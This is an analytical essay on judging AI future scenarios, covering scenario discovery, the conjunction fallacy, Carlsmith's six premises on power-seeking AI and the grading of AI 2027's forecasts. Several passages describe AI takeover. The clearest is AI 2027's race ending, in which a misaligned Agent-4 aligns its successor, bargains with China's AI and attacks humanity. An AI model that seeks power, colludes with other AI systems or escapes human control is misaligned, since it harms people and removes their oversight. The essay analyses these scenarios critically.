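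*Scenario discovery* finds the conditions behind the failures. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, describe it as a quantitative method that defines a scenario as a set of future states in which a proposed policy misses its goals. The British government's experts chose their scenarios first and left officials to test policies against them, whereas scenario discovery starts with the tests and derives the scenarios from the results. Lempert (2020), drawing on a 2010 paper he wrote with Benjamin Bryant, prefers this order because experts who pick scenarios by hand bring in biases and inconsistencies, and can miss the few scenarios that matter for the decision.

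The computer searches for a short description that covers most of the failures and few of the successes. In the illustration, "control fails" covers four of the five breakdowns and no good endings. "Job loss is high" is a worse description because it covers only three breakdowns and also one good ending. Adding "and the government doesn't redistribute" removes the good ending but leaves only two of the breakdowns. Between them, this longer description and "control fails" cover all five.

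*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a real case. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a Californian water agency, had written a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. RAND's team tested the plan in 200 computer runs, varying six factors, and in 120 of them the cost was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. These failures came from three changes occurring together: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less of that rain reaching the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than expected. The plan should do fairly well if only one or two of these happen, so testing one change at a time would have missed the danger.

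The team then kept the same early investments but let managers check the gap between supply and demand every five years and correct it. Costly runs fell from 120 to about 30. Most of the failures had therefore depended on the boundary assumption that nobody would respond for 25 years. AI scenarios that hold laws and benefits fixed for a decade make the same assumption.

In another case, changing one assumption reversed the conclusion. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed a law committing the federal government to back terrorism insurance, and in 2007 it had to decide whether to renew the law. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but both had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues varied the payment from 0% to 100% of the losses and ran thousands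 of combinations of 17 factors. They found that renewal would save taxpayers money at almost any level of payment above zero. The official estimates had depended on an assumption about what Congress would do, just as the Citrini memo depends on Congress being deadlocked.

These accounts come from the method's own developers, so they are likely to be favourable. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) points out that the usual way of applying the method takes a lot of computation and samples the possible futures thinly, which can weaken the results statistically. Suppose a plan fails only when three independent conditions coincide, and each occurs in a tenth of the runs. The failure then appears in one run in a thousand on average, and a set of 200 runs has an 82% chance of not containing it.

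A larger obstacle for AI scenarios is that the method needs a model. Hydrologists can calculate what happens to an aquifer when less rain falls, but nobody has a comparable model of what a legislature does when a fifth of office workers lose their jobs. A computer can still show which assumptions lead to which endings inside a model, but those endings should not be taken as predictions.

### A trial on AI crises

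In August 2026, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues applied the same principles to AI without a computer model. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, they ask what a government would need to be able to do, whichever crisis came. They collected 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class, they chose three yes-or-no factors, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit every combination.

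The team then took a list of 65 government capabilities, such as containing an AI model already in use. For each capability in each scenario, raters judge whether it would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. So far the team has rated only 13 of the 65, each at most twice, and it treats its rankings as tentative.

Even so, the trial shows how the method can help people who disagree about risk. The team ranked the capabilities under several rules that a government might adopt, such as "useful in many futures and rarely harmful" or "insurance against the worst case". Getting institutions to act and co-ordinating with other countries came near the top under nearly every rule. If fuller ratings confirm that, a government could start on both without first deciding which future it fears most. The order changed when the team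 counted only capabilities that would alter the course of the crisis. Getting institutions to act then met that test in just 4% of scenarios, while containing AI already in use rose to 32%.

Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so a government with 11 of the 12 might be little better off than one with none. This is the reverse of the water agency's pattern, because success here depends on many conditions holding at once. The requirement for all 12 is a small team's judgement about things no government has tried.

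Mengesha and colleagues weighted all scenarios equally to avoid making predictions. They acknowledge that this isn't neutral, because the choice of scenarios then determines how much weight each kind of threat gets. They cite an American precedent in which 12 of the 15 planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards that threat. Their own collection is also skewed. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, they kept the more severe one, and most of the collection resembles the British Take-Off scenario more than Slow Burn. "Useful in 32% of scenarios" is therefore a share of this collection and can't be used as a probability.

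### From combinations to chances

The three-assumption illustration ends in breakdown in 5 of its 8 combinations, or 62.5%. That would be the probability of breakdown only if all eight were equally likely. Suppose instead that control has a 10% chance of failing, high job loss has a 50% chance, and so does a lack of redistribution. If the three are independent, the chance of breakdown is

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.50 \times 0.50 = 32.5\%.$$

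| What the author assumes about redistribution | Chance of breakdown |
|---|---|
| A 50% chance that there is none | 32.5% |
| There is certainly none | 55% |
| There certainly is some | 10% |
| High job loss cuts the chance of none to 20% | 19% |
| High job loss raises the chance of none to 80% | 46% |

The risk rises from 32.5% to 55% if the author assumes that Congress does nothing, and falls to 10% if the author assumes that the government pays everyone a dividend. Either assumption may take up only a sentence in a scenario that is mostly about the AI.

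The last two rows drop the assumption of independence. If laid-off voters demand payments, the feedback is balancing and the risk falls to 19%. If the owners of AI use their gains to block new taxes, the feedback is reinforcing and the risk rises to 46%. The chances of failed control and of high job loss are the same in both rows, so the difference comes from how people respond to job loss.

Probabilities can also change which policy looks best. Suppose a government can guarantee either control or redistribution, but not both. One of the four remaining combinations ends in breakdown if it guarantees control, and two of the four do if it guarantees redistribution. Control therefore looks better by a simple count, but with the chances above, guaranteeing control leaves a 25% risk of breakdown, while guaranteeing redistribution leaves only 10%.

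The government doesn't need an exact probability to choose. In this illustration, with the three assumptions independent, redistribution is the better guarantee whenever the chance of losing control is below 25%, so officials who put that chance at 2% and officials who put it at 20% can support the same policy. Lempert and colleagues recommend asking, as this comparison does, what someone would have to believe to prefer the other option. But the comparison treats every breakdown as equally bad. Anyone who thinks that losing control is permanent and a jobs crisis isn't has a good reason to guarantee control even if the chance of losing it is well below 25%.

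### Why detail makes a scenario seem likelier

The arithmetic in the illustration is easy, but people have to estimate the probabilities that go into it, and people make a well-documented mistake when they judge stories. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this mistake in an experiment published in 1983. They tested 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982.

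One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Both averages can't be right, because every future with an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension. The forecasters were also inconsistent about a 30% fall in American oil consumption, which they put at 0.22% by itself and 0.36% together with a dramatic price rise.

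This is the *conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge how likely the result would be if the cause occurred, and let that influence their estimate of the chance that both happen. An invasion of Poland would have made a diplomatic break quite likely, but the invasion itself was improbable.

No forecaster in the experiment saw both versions, so nobody contradicted themselves outright. That makes the experiment more relevant to AI scenarios, because a reader normally sees only one version of a story. The claim "US unemployment passes 10% by 2030" sounds bold. It sounds better reasoned when expanded to "AI agents take over office work, spending collapses, and US unemployment passes 10% by 2030", but the longer claim can't be more likely than the shorter one.

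How often people make this mistake depends partly on how the question is worded. In another of their studies, 65% of students thought it more common for a man to be over 55 *and* have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Only 25% made the error when asked how many men out of 100 fit each description, and 11% did when they first estimated how many of the men were over 55. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer built a wider criticism on results like these, arguing that many such biases can disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Someone judging a scenario can use frequencies without taking sides by asking, "Out of 100 futures in which AI does most office work, in how many does Congress pass no new benefits?"

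*Burdensome Details*, an essay on the Istanbul experiment, proposes a harsher remedy. It argues that the forecasters should have been alarmed by the word "and" and cut their estimates at least fourfold. That may have been right for the forecast about an invasion of Poland, but it is a poor general rule. If a scenario already has AI replacing most accountants, adding "and some accountants look for other work" barely lowers its probability. Forecasters should multiply their estimate by the probability of the new detail given everything before it, which can be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

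Authors should keep the details in their scenarios, because critics can check an explanation of how layoffs lead to unpaid mortgages but not a bare claim that "society collapses". However, authors should estimate the probability of the ending separately, without looking at the story.

### When every future seems likely

Writing several scenarios instead of one may not solve the problem, even though each story competes with the others. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, tested this by having experts imagine many possible futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results for Econlib (2006).

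Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%, as they must when exactly one of the outcomes will happen. Afterwards, the average expert gave the Canadian outcomes a total of 158%. The exercise also raised their estimates for events that never took place. It had the worst effect on open-minded experts in the subject, although Tetlock had found that open-minded people usually forecast better. Experts who dismissed odd possibilities out of hand did better in this exercise.

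The experts' probabilities adding up to 158% is stronger evidence than their loss of accuracy, because that total is wrong whatever happens. The loss of accuracy depends on how events turned out. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made its break-up seem more likely would look bad afterwards. If Quebec had seceded, the same experts would have looked far-sighted.

Scenario writers can check for this error by giving each ending a probability, adding one for "none of these", and making sure the total is 100%. Scaling an inflated total back down only partly fixes the error. Suppose a reader gives four exclusive endings 60%, 40%, 38% and 20%. Dividing each by 1.58 brings them to 38%, 25%, 24% and 13%, but if the most vivid story's probability was inflated the most, its share is still too large. It is safer to write down the probabilities before reading the stories and to give a reason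 for every later change.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Splitting the path to a vivid ending into steps and estimating each one can help keep the ending from seeming too likely. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in 2021 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, for what amounts to loss of control to AI by 2070. He gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The last column shows what the overall probability would be if that premise were certain and his other estimates stayed the same.

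| Premise | Carlsmith's chance | Result if certain |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 7.9% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 6.4% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it doesn't seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
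| Some of the AI in use seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Multiplying the six gives

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 5\%.$$

The table works as a sensitivity test. Convincing everyone that people will want to build such AI would hardly change the result, but settling how hard it is to make safe, or whether people could stop it after the first disasters, could more than double it. Critics should therefore focus on those two premises, each put at 40%.

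Small disagreements about the premises can also change the result a lot. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 2%. Most people couldn't defend choosing 50% over 40% on questions like these, so the 5% is much less exact than it looks. Carlsmith revised his estimate in 2022 to more than 10%.

The main objection is that splitting an event into stages can push its probability too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. People hesitate to put any single stage at 95% or more, so multiplying enough stages always gives a small number. Ten stages at 80% each come to 11%, whatever the stages are about. People also forget to assume that the earlier stages have happened. When they judge the fifth premise, they should picture a world in which AI has already done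 a trillion dollars of damage and its developers have failed to prevent it, but many will judge it as if they were still in the present.

An invented example shows how large this error can be. Suppose AI is either hard to control or easy to control, with a 50% chance of each. Three safeguards stand in the way of disaster. If AI is hard to control, each fails with a probability of 90%, and if it is easy, each fails with a probability of 10%. Someone who considers each safeguard separately will correctly give it a 50% chance of failing, and will then multiply three of these to get 12.5%. But the safeguards tend to fail together. The true chance that all three fail is

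$$0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3 = 36.5\%.$$

If the first safeguard fails, that is evidence that AI is hard to control, so the chance that the second also fails rises to 82%. If the second does fail, the chance that the third fails rises to 89%.

Carlsmith made each premise conditional on the earlier ones, so multiplying their probabilities is valid. The objection is that people may not be able to imagine a world in which five earlier premises have already come true, so multiplying the resulting estimates can make a scenario seem too unlikely. This doesn't justify returning to a single estimate of the whole story, because the conjunction fallacy can make a detailed story seem too likely.

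Carlsmith's chain also covers only one route to disaster. A disaster in which a few people use obedient AI to take power doesn't pass through his third premise, so its probability comes on top of his 5%. Chains for hopeful endings have the same limitation. People either keep control until 2070 or they don't, so the chances of those two outcomes must add up to 100%. If an author lists six things that must go right for people to keep control, gives each 80% and multiplies them to get 26%, that figure and Carlsmith's 5% leave 69% unaccounted for. Authors who multiply long chains can easily give their futures too little probability in total, whereas Tetlock's experts gave theirs too much. An author can check for this quickly by also working out the chain for the opposite ending.

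## Recognising a scenario fitted to its conclusion

A sensitivity test shows which assumption decides the ending, but not why the author chose it. If the author chose it because it produced the ending, the scenario is not evidence for that ending, however well its steps fit together. But an author can also have good reasons for knowing the ending in advance.

Suppose three economists each write a scenario about AI and American jobs. The first states at the start that unemployment will reach 15% and asks what would have to happen for it to get there. This is *backcasting*, a legitimate method that John Robinson named in 1982 in work on energy policy. Robinson (1990) proposed it in *Futures under glass* for studying changes 20 to 100 years ahead. The UK government's *The Futures Toolkit* gives officials a seven-step version. They start from a future they want, build a timeline back to the present,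 mark the events that must occur, and sort these by how much control they have over them. A backcast shows what a future requires, so even a complete timeline can still show that the future is hard to reach if most of the necessary events are outside anyone's control.

The second economist expects 15% before she starts. She works through her assumptions, gets 9%, and publishes that figure. Nearly everybody who writes about AI holds some view beforehand, but hers does not distort her result.

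The third economist also gets 9%. He then shortens the time that companies need to adopt AI from five years to two, drops a benefit that Congress would probably have extended, and reaches 15%. He has fitted the scenario to its conclusion, because he changed his assumptions to get a higher figure and then published that figure as their result. His finished story could be identical to the first economist's, so readers have to look for signs of fitting in the assumptions or find out how he worked.

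### How small choices add up

A hypothetical unemployment fund has $5 billion in reserve and takes in $8 billion a year. Each year a million people lose their jobs and draw $1,500 a month for six months, which costs the fund $9 billion.

| Inputs | Paid out each year | Taken in each year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $9.0 billion | $8.0 billion | Empty after 5 years |
| All four 10% less favourable | $12.0 billion | $7.2 billion | Empty after about a year |
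| All four 10% more favourable | $6.6 billion | $8.8 billion | Never empty |

Few critics would dispute a 10% change in one input, but here four such changes together decide whether the fund survives. All four make disaster more likely, which is a clue that the scenario was fitted to its conclusion. If an author's errors were independent and equally likely to go in either direction, four errors would all favour disaster one time in 16, and ten would do so one time in 1,024. Real errors are rarely independent. Someone who thinks AI is advancing fast will honestly choose values for several inputs that favour the same outcome, so the pattern is a reason to ask for evidence on each input but doesn't prove bad faith.

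An author can steer a scenario towards its ending more through the structure of the story than through its numbers. For example, companies could lay people off the week the AI is ready, while the legislature takes two years to pass a tax. In reality, contracts, lawsuits and failed software projects slow companies down too. The author could also leave out the tax altogether. Omitting a response is fair if the author says so and explains why, as the Government Office for Science does with new British policy. But if the author then presents the empty fund as what will happen, the scenario has been fitted to its conclusion.

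The choice of final year can also decide the ending. If the fund runs out of money in year 5 and the legislature refills it in year 6, a scenario that stops in year 5 ends in collapse, while one that continues to year 7 includes the rescue. The choice of which run to publish matters too. If an author tried 20 combinations of inputs, found that the fund survived in 17 and wrote up one of the other three, every number in the published version might be defensible, but readers wouldn't learn the most useful fact, which is how often the fund survived.

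Some authors answer objections by saying they wrote "a scenario, not a prediction". The Business Times column *If everything is an AI crisis, then nothing is* objects that this phrase gave the Citrini memo "wiggle room" to make improbable claims without vigorously defending them. The phrase can be accurate, and it excuses an author from giving a probability, but it doesn't answer an objection to one of the steps between the assumptions and the ending. The author still has to defend those steps and explain why the assumptions are worth considering.

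### How AI 2027 got its date

Outsiders rarely learn how an author arrived at an assumption. AI 2027 is an exception because one of its authors later tried to reconstruct where its date came from.

According to his account, the team first put the arrival of human-level general AI in 2027 because that was his median, the year by which he gave it a 50% chance of arriving. He had based it on arguments about how much companies would gain by training AI to act on its own, and on a crude early version of one of the models the team later published. The team then worked on the story and the models in parallel for months, editing each in light of the other. The later modelling and other new evidence moved his median to 2028. The team considered setting the story a year later, but decided that this would take a lot of time and hardly change its implications, so they put the difference in a footnote.

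The team used the supporting forecast of computing power directly in the story, and early research on AI goals largely determined the goals of the AI in it. The timelines model was mostly a check, and the team put perhaps a twentieth as much effort into it as into the story.

The date did not come from the published model, and readers who assumed it did thought the date was better supported than it was. The agreement between model and story is weak evidence, because the same people produced both and would have accepted a wide range of results. By the author's account, they would have rewritten the story if the model had led them to think 2027 was implausible.

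A check is more informative the more likely it is to fail a wrong answer. Suppose a reader thinks a date has a 50% chance of being roughly right. If a model would support a right date 95% of the time and a wrong one 80% of the time, its support raises that chance to only 54%. If it would support a wrong date only 30% of the time, the chance rises to 76%.

The account doesn't show that anyone fitted the ending. The author's median was a forecast that he held before the story existed, and when the evidence moved it, he published the later figure. Someone fitting a model to a date would have adjusted the model until it returned 2027. The date also can't have decided the ending by itself, since both endings of AI 2027 share it. (All this depends on the memory of people who were answering critics. Someone close to the project thinks the models influenced the authors' beliefs even less than they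 suppose.)

Defenders of this way of working argue that a forecaster's judgement draws on far more than a simple model can include, so the model should be used to check whether the basic premise is absurd. That is reasonable, but somebody then has to check the model. The team sent its timelines write-up to the reviewers of later drafts of the story, but believes almost none of them looked at it. It asked professional forecasters mainly for values to put into the model rather than for criticism of its structure. None of the reviewers raised the objections that titotal published two months after the launch.

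In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can come years before the median. For example, if a forecaster gives 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 20%, 2028 15%, 2029 10%, and everything later, including never, 45%, then 2027 is the most likely year but the median is 2029. There is also an 80% chance that a story set in 2027 has the wrong year.

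### Does detail expose a bad assumption?

Writing a future out in detail can force an author to notice problems that a general argument hides. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* turns this into a test for policies. Anyone who proposes a policy should be able to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at every step what happens next and whether each actor has already done what best serves its interests. An author who proposes retraining laid-off workers, for example, has to name the jobs they will move into and explain why AI won't take those too. The AI Futures Project claims only that failing the test is a warning. It compares a passing story to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand but which isn't enough to win the contract.

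The most revealing example is the team's work on the recommendation that was to follow AI 2027. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could take over coding. While writing, they realised that a robust agreement would need verification and that much of the technology for it didn't exist, so they went back to an earlier point in the story and added a crash programme to develop it.

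The detail exposed a gap, as it was meant to, and the authors closed it with a new assumption because the ending needed one. Whether such an edit is legitimate depends on what they claim for the finished text. In a prediction, it would amount to fitting the scenario to its conclusion, but in a plan it is useful because it shows readers that somebody has to pay for the programme.

Readers discussing the proposal with the AI Futures Project raised two objections relevant to fitting. One pointed out that governments under erratic leaders don't reliably follow their interests. The reply was that a plan may depend on a leader acting against incentives if its author argues why the leader would. Another reader observed that every detailed scenario settles, usually implicitly, who may decide, who can overrule them and who complies without enforcement. For example, an author can stop a race by writing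 "the government pauses development" without giving anyone in the story the legal power to do so.

Like Tetlock's experts, authors can come to believe in a future by imagining it, and the AI Futures Project warns that they may do so while still confused about parts they glossed over. It suggests a good question for anyone whose policy works in only one scenario: how much did the author have to change the future they expected to make the policy matter?

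James Pethokoukis, who writes in favour of faster economic growth, would be stricter. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) borrows a legal maxim that allows a jury to disregard all of a witness's testimony if the witness has told one material lie. He suggests that readers may likewise treat a whole scenario as absurd if one of its key premises is plainly absurd. He comes close to judging AI 2040 this way, because he finds its economic argument weak even if one accepts the technology it describes.

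The analogy is poor because a lie is evidence about the witness's honesty, which affects all the testimony, while a bad premise affects only the conclusions that depend on it. If AI 2040's economics are wrong, its picture of a country where 8% of people work may be wrong too, but its calculation of how long a secret project would need with 1.5% of the chips is unaffected. Readers would do better to remove the absurd premise and see whether the ending still follows. If it doesn't, and the author hasn't defended the premise, a likely explanation is that the scenario was fitted to its conclusion. AI 2040's wise American leaders are a premise of this kind, except that Scott Alexander concedes that the authors stipulated them.

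Sarma and colleagues propose outside scrutiny instead. They observe that one team or person typically produces each influential forecasting model, and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the results or find coding errors, though titotal did some of this for AI 2027. Their examples of compromised independence concern tests of AI, not scenarios. For instance, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed to it did not know this.

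A scenario author can have a conflict of interest that isn't financial. Someone who has publicly predicted disaster, or abundance, for ten years has a reputation to protect, whoever funds their work. Independence is also hard to find in such a small field. Sarma and colleagues thank Kokotajlo, among others, for feedback, and language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted their review.

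### Six questions

A reader who has only the finished text can ask:

1. **Did the ending come first?** If so, does the author admit it?
2. **Does the winning side run into trouble?** Compare its setbacks with the losing side's.
3. **Who has a reason to react but doesn't?** Include voters, rivals, courts and customers.
4. **Would the ending survive five more years?** Look for problems that the author leaves unsolved on the last page.
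5. **What happened to the other versions?** Ask how many the author tried and how they ended.
6. **What will the author defend?** There should be some claim that a critic could show to be wrong.

The questions are of little use if readers ask them only about endings they dislike. AI 2027's race ending, in which AI wipes out humanity, makes a good pair with Amodei's hopeful essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The essay describes the five to ten years after the arrival of AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs in millions of copies. As chief executive of Anthropic, Amodei has a commercial interest in the subject, and he mentions the danger of sounding like a propagandist.

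| Question | AI 2027, race ending | *Machines of Loving Grace* |
|---|---|---|
| Did the ending come first? | The authors deny it | Yes, openly |
| Does the winning side run into trouble? | Before the committee's vote, but hardly afterwards | In science, but not in keeping AI under control |
| Who doesn't react? | The public, once the economy booms | Rival governments that see themselves losing |
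| Would it survive five more years? | Yes | Uncertain, because income is unresolved |
| What happened to other versions? | One other ending published, at least one draft discarded | A later essay covers the dangers |
| What will the author defend? | A prediction | Predictions that hold if everything goes right |

### The race ending

Kokotajlo and colleagues report that they weren't aiming for any particular ending, and that they scrapped their first complete version and started again. Readers have only their word for this, and it would help to know how the discarded draft ended. There is some indirect support in a footnote, where they say the hopeful ending was harder to write because there they *were* trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. This suggests that disaster followed more easily from their premises, at least in their own judgement, but it doesn't show whether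 the premises are right.

The story is weakest on the second question. People fail to align Agent-4, yet Agent-4 succeeds in aligning its own successor, the bargain with China's AI holds, and the attack on humanity works. Agent-4 does AI research better than any person, so it could well align its successor where people failed to align it. But that skill would help it less with the bargain or the attack. If each of the three had an independent 80% chance of succeeding, all three would succeed only 51% of the time, and one visible failure might warn people.

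The race ending does better on the remaining questions. Companies and governments react to one another throughout, although the public is conveniently content to lose its jobs. A longer story couldn't reverse the outcome, because humanity is extinct. And because the stated "goal is predictive accuracy", the ending can't be defended as only a scenario.

### *Machines of Loving Grace*

Amodei sets out to describe a world in which "everything goes right". He sets aside the question of when powerful AI will arrive and assumes it comes reasonably soon. He expects that, within the following decade, AI will make it possible to cure most mental illness, defeat most diseases and bring many of the benefits to poor countries.

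His scenario does include obstacles. Experiments on cells and people take time, data may be missing, some systems are too complex to predict, laws and habits slow everything down, and nobody can break the laws of physics. For these reasons he rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days. He also gives specific reasons to expect rapid progress in biology. A tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, arguably drive more than half the progress, and he thinks they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. As evidence, he notes that scientists knew of the bacterial system behind CRISPR for about 25 years before anyone realised it could be used to edit genes.

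However, he leaves out the obstacle that separates his future from AI 2027's. When he discusses human constraints, he assumes an aligned AI that wouldn't want to break laws or harm people, and he leaves unaligned AI to discussions of risk. His essay therefore can't be evidence that people will keep control, and he doesn't offer it as such.

One of his economic figures shows how much a hopeful ending can depend on a single input. In what he calls a dream scenario, developing economies grow by 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He calculates that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 per person to China's present level in five to ten years. China's level is roughly $13,000. Growth of 20% a year would raise $2,000 to about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten, so income comes close to China's level only at the end of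 that period. If the population also grows by 2.5% a year, income per person reaches only about $9,700 after ten years. With total growth of 10% a year, the rate that several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century, it would reach $5,200 after ten years even if the population didn't grow.

Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, and notes that it could improve propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in AI, restrict its rivals' access to chips, and share the benefits with countries that support it. Under this plan, the rivals would eventually be better off accepting the same bargain. But a rival that saw this coming would have reason to act before the lead became decisive, by stealing the AI, attacking chip factories or threatening war. Amodei acknowledges that the strategy would be very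 difficult, but he doesn't work out what such a reaction would lead to.

The story's end date also helps it reach its conclusion. Amodei expects people to stay economically useful for a while, because they can do whatever part of a job AI can't. He thinks this will no longer hold in the long run, and that the present economic system will stop making sense. He mentions a large basic income as a possible part of the answer but leaves the question open. His period of five to ten years could therefore end before most people lose their wages, just as the Citrini memo ends while two bills that might have helped are still in Congress.

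Amodei has since discussed the dangers in a follow-up essay, which Zvi reviews in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. So he does not hide them, but readers of the two essays still have to work out which assumption leads to one future instead of the other.

His claims are sincere and often specific, but they are hard to test because they depend on everything going right. If AI arrives and the diseases remain, a defender can always reply that something went wrong. A list of what has to go right would fix this.

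Neither text shows clear signs that its authors adjusted the assumptions until the ending appeared. Both are most lenient towards whichever side wins.

### Making an ending harder to fit

An author can publish the assumptions before writing the story, with a date, a range for each input and the year in which the story will end. Readers can then see any later change, such as the removal of a benefit law, and the author has to explain it. An author could still try out endings in private first, but reviewers would see the assumptions without a gripping story to distract them. AI 2027's reviewers might have found the flaws in its timelines model if they had received the model without the story.

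People who expect a different ending make better critics than sympathetic readers. CFG asked an independent group of experts to comment on its scenarios, and Kokotajlo and colleagues promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives to their own scenario. An alternative is a stronger test than a comment, because commenters usually work on the existing draft and leave its structure alone. The strongest test would give an opponent the same list of assumptions and ask for a complete story. If the opponent reaches another ending without breaking any of them, the assumptions don't determine the ending.

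The UK government describes a workshop exercise that is close to a test for fitting. One group builds a timeline forwards from the present and another builds one backwards from the future, and neither looks at the other's board for half an hour. Both groups know the intended outcome, though, because the exercise is for planning. To detect fitting, the organiser would need to give the forward group only the starting assumptions and see what outcome it reaches.

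Authors can also write a second ending themselves, as CFG does for each of its scenarios. It should keep the premises and change one event, unlike the pair written for the Plateau scenario. It should also go against the author's expectations. Kokotajlo and colleagues could keep Agent-4 and the vote to continue, but let the bargain between the two AI systems break down in 2029, while people still run the power stations. Amodei could keep his millions of tireless geniuses and their cures, but let an elected government use them to make sure it never loses another election.

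## Checking a scenario against events

Until a scenario's ending is due, readers can check only the claims it makes about earlier dates. By December 2026, AI 2027 was 20 months old and the Citrini memo was nine months old, so the dates for some claims in both had passed.

### Choosing what to watch

An indicator is an event or figure that a scenario leads readers to expect by a certain date. It needs a threshold and a source that the author doesn't control. Without them, a prediction such as "AI disrupts the job market" can hardly fail. A version that could fail is "The United States has fewer than 5.5 million job openings in October 2026, according to official statistics."

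The most useful indicators are those on which rival scenarios disagree. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a reader gives breakdown a 20% chance and adaptation 80%, and ignores other endings. AI capability then jumps. If the jump had a 90% chance in either case, the reader should still give breakdown 20%, however impressive the new AI is. Next, serious unrest breaks out, which had a 60% chance if society was heading for breakdown and a 20% chance if it was adapting. The chance of breakdown rises to

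$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.60}{0.20 \times 0.60 + 0.80 \times 0.20} \approx 43\%.$$

If there had been no unrest, the scenario's probability would have fallen to 11%. Most AI news, like the capability jump, does little to distinguish hopeful scenarios from grim ones, because both tend to start from fast progress.

A reader can easily count one cause twice. Riots in two cities over the same rise in fuel prices are close to a single piece of evidence, but a reader who treats them as independent will arrive at 69%. Another mistake is to wait for a figure that changes late. In the Citrini memo, high earners who lose their jobs live on savings for two or three quarters, so spending data confirm the slump only after it is well under way, whereas job openings would fall sooner.

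### How AI 2027's numbers held up

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the speed of real progress with the speed in the story. A score of 100% means reality is on pace, and 50% means it is moving half as fast. The graders scored 15 predictions, averaged the scores within each category and combined the categories. The result was between 58% and 66%, depending on the type of average, which they summarise as roughly 65%.

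The unweighted average of the 15 predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. But seven of them are about computing power, and the graders didn't want hardware to make up almost half the grade. That is reasonable, because their main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, but the choice affects the dates. In the story, going from automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027, which began 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the transition runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. The graders also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moves their own estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

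The individual results vary widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, AI 2027 had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the forecast.
- The best-valued AI company was worth $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June.
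- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of a central run of the authors' model, but at 66% of the pace of the line they had originally published, which contained an error.
- The leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, not three to nine.

The authors graded their own forecast, and the time-horizon result shows how much that can matter, because the grade depends on which line they choose for the comparison. They published both figures. Their grade for how much AI sped up research may be too harsh. They had overestimated that speedup in early 2025, so a real gain during the year looked like no gain against their forecast, as AI Futures Project (2026) points out in a reply to a reader.

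Some of the predictions for 2026 are also due. AI 2027 predicts that the leading company will be earning $55 billion a year by then and be worth $2.5 trillion. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that Anthropic had passed the predicted revenue by July. Another Reuters report, *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*, said that in September OpenAI was seeking money at little more than half the predicted value. AI 2027 also predicts an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of the year, which is far longer than METR can measure reliably.

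Rescaling a forecast after a slow year is sensible, but an author who can always stretch the timetable can never be proved wrong. Setting a limit in advance would help, such as dropping the model if progress falls below 30% of the pace it predicted. Stretching the timetable can also change how the scenario ends. In the earlier unemployment benefit example, the benefit came two months late on the faster curve. At 65% of that pace, AI takes six months instead of four to go from one-week to one-month tasks, and the benefit arrives just in time because the government still moves at the same speed.

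### Citrini's October

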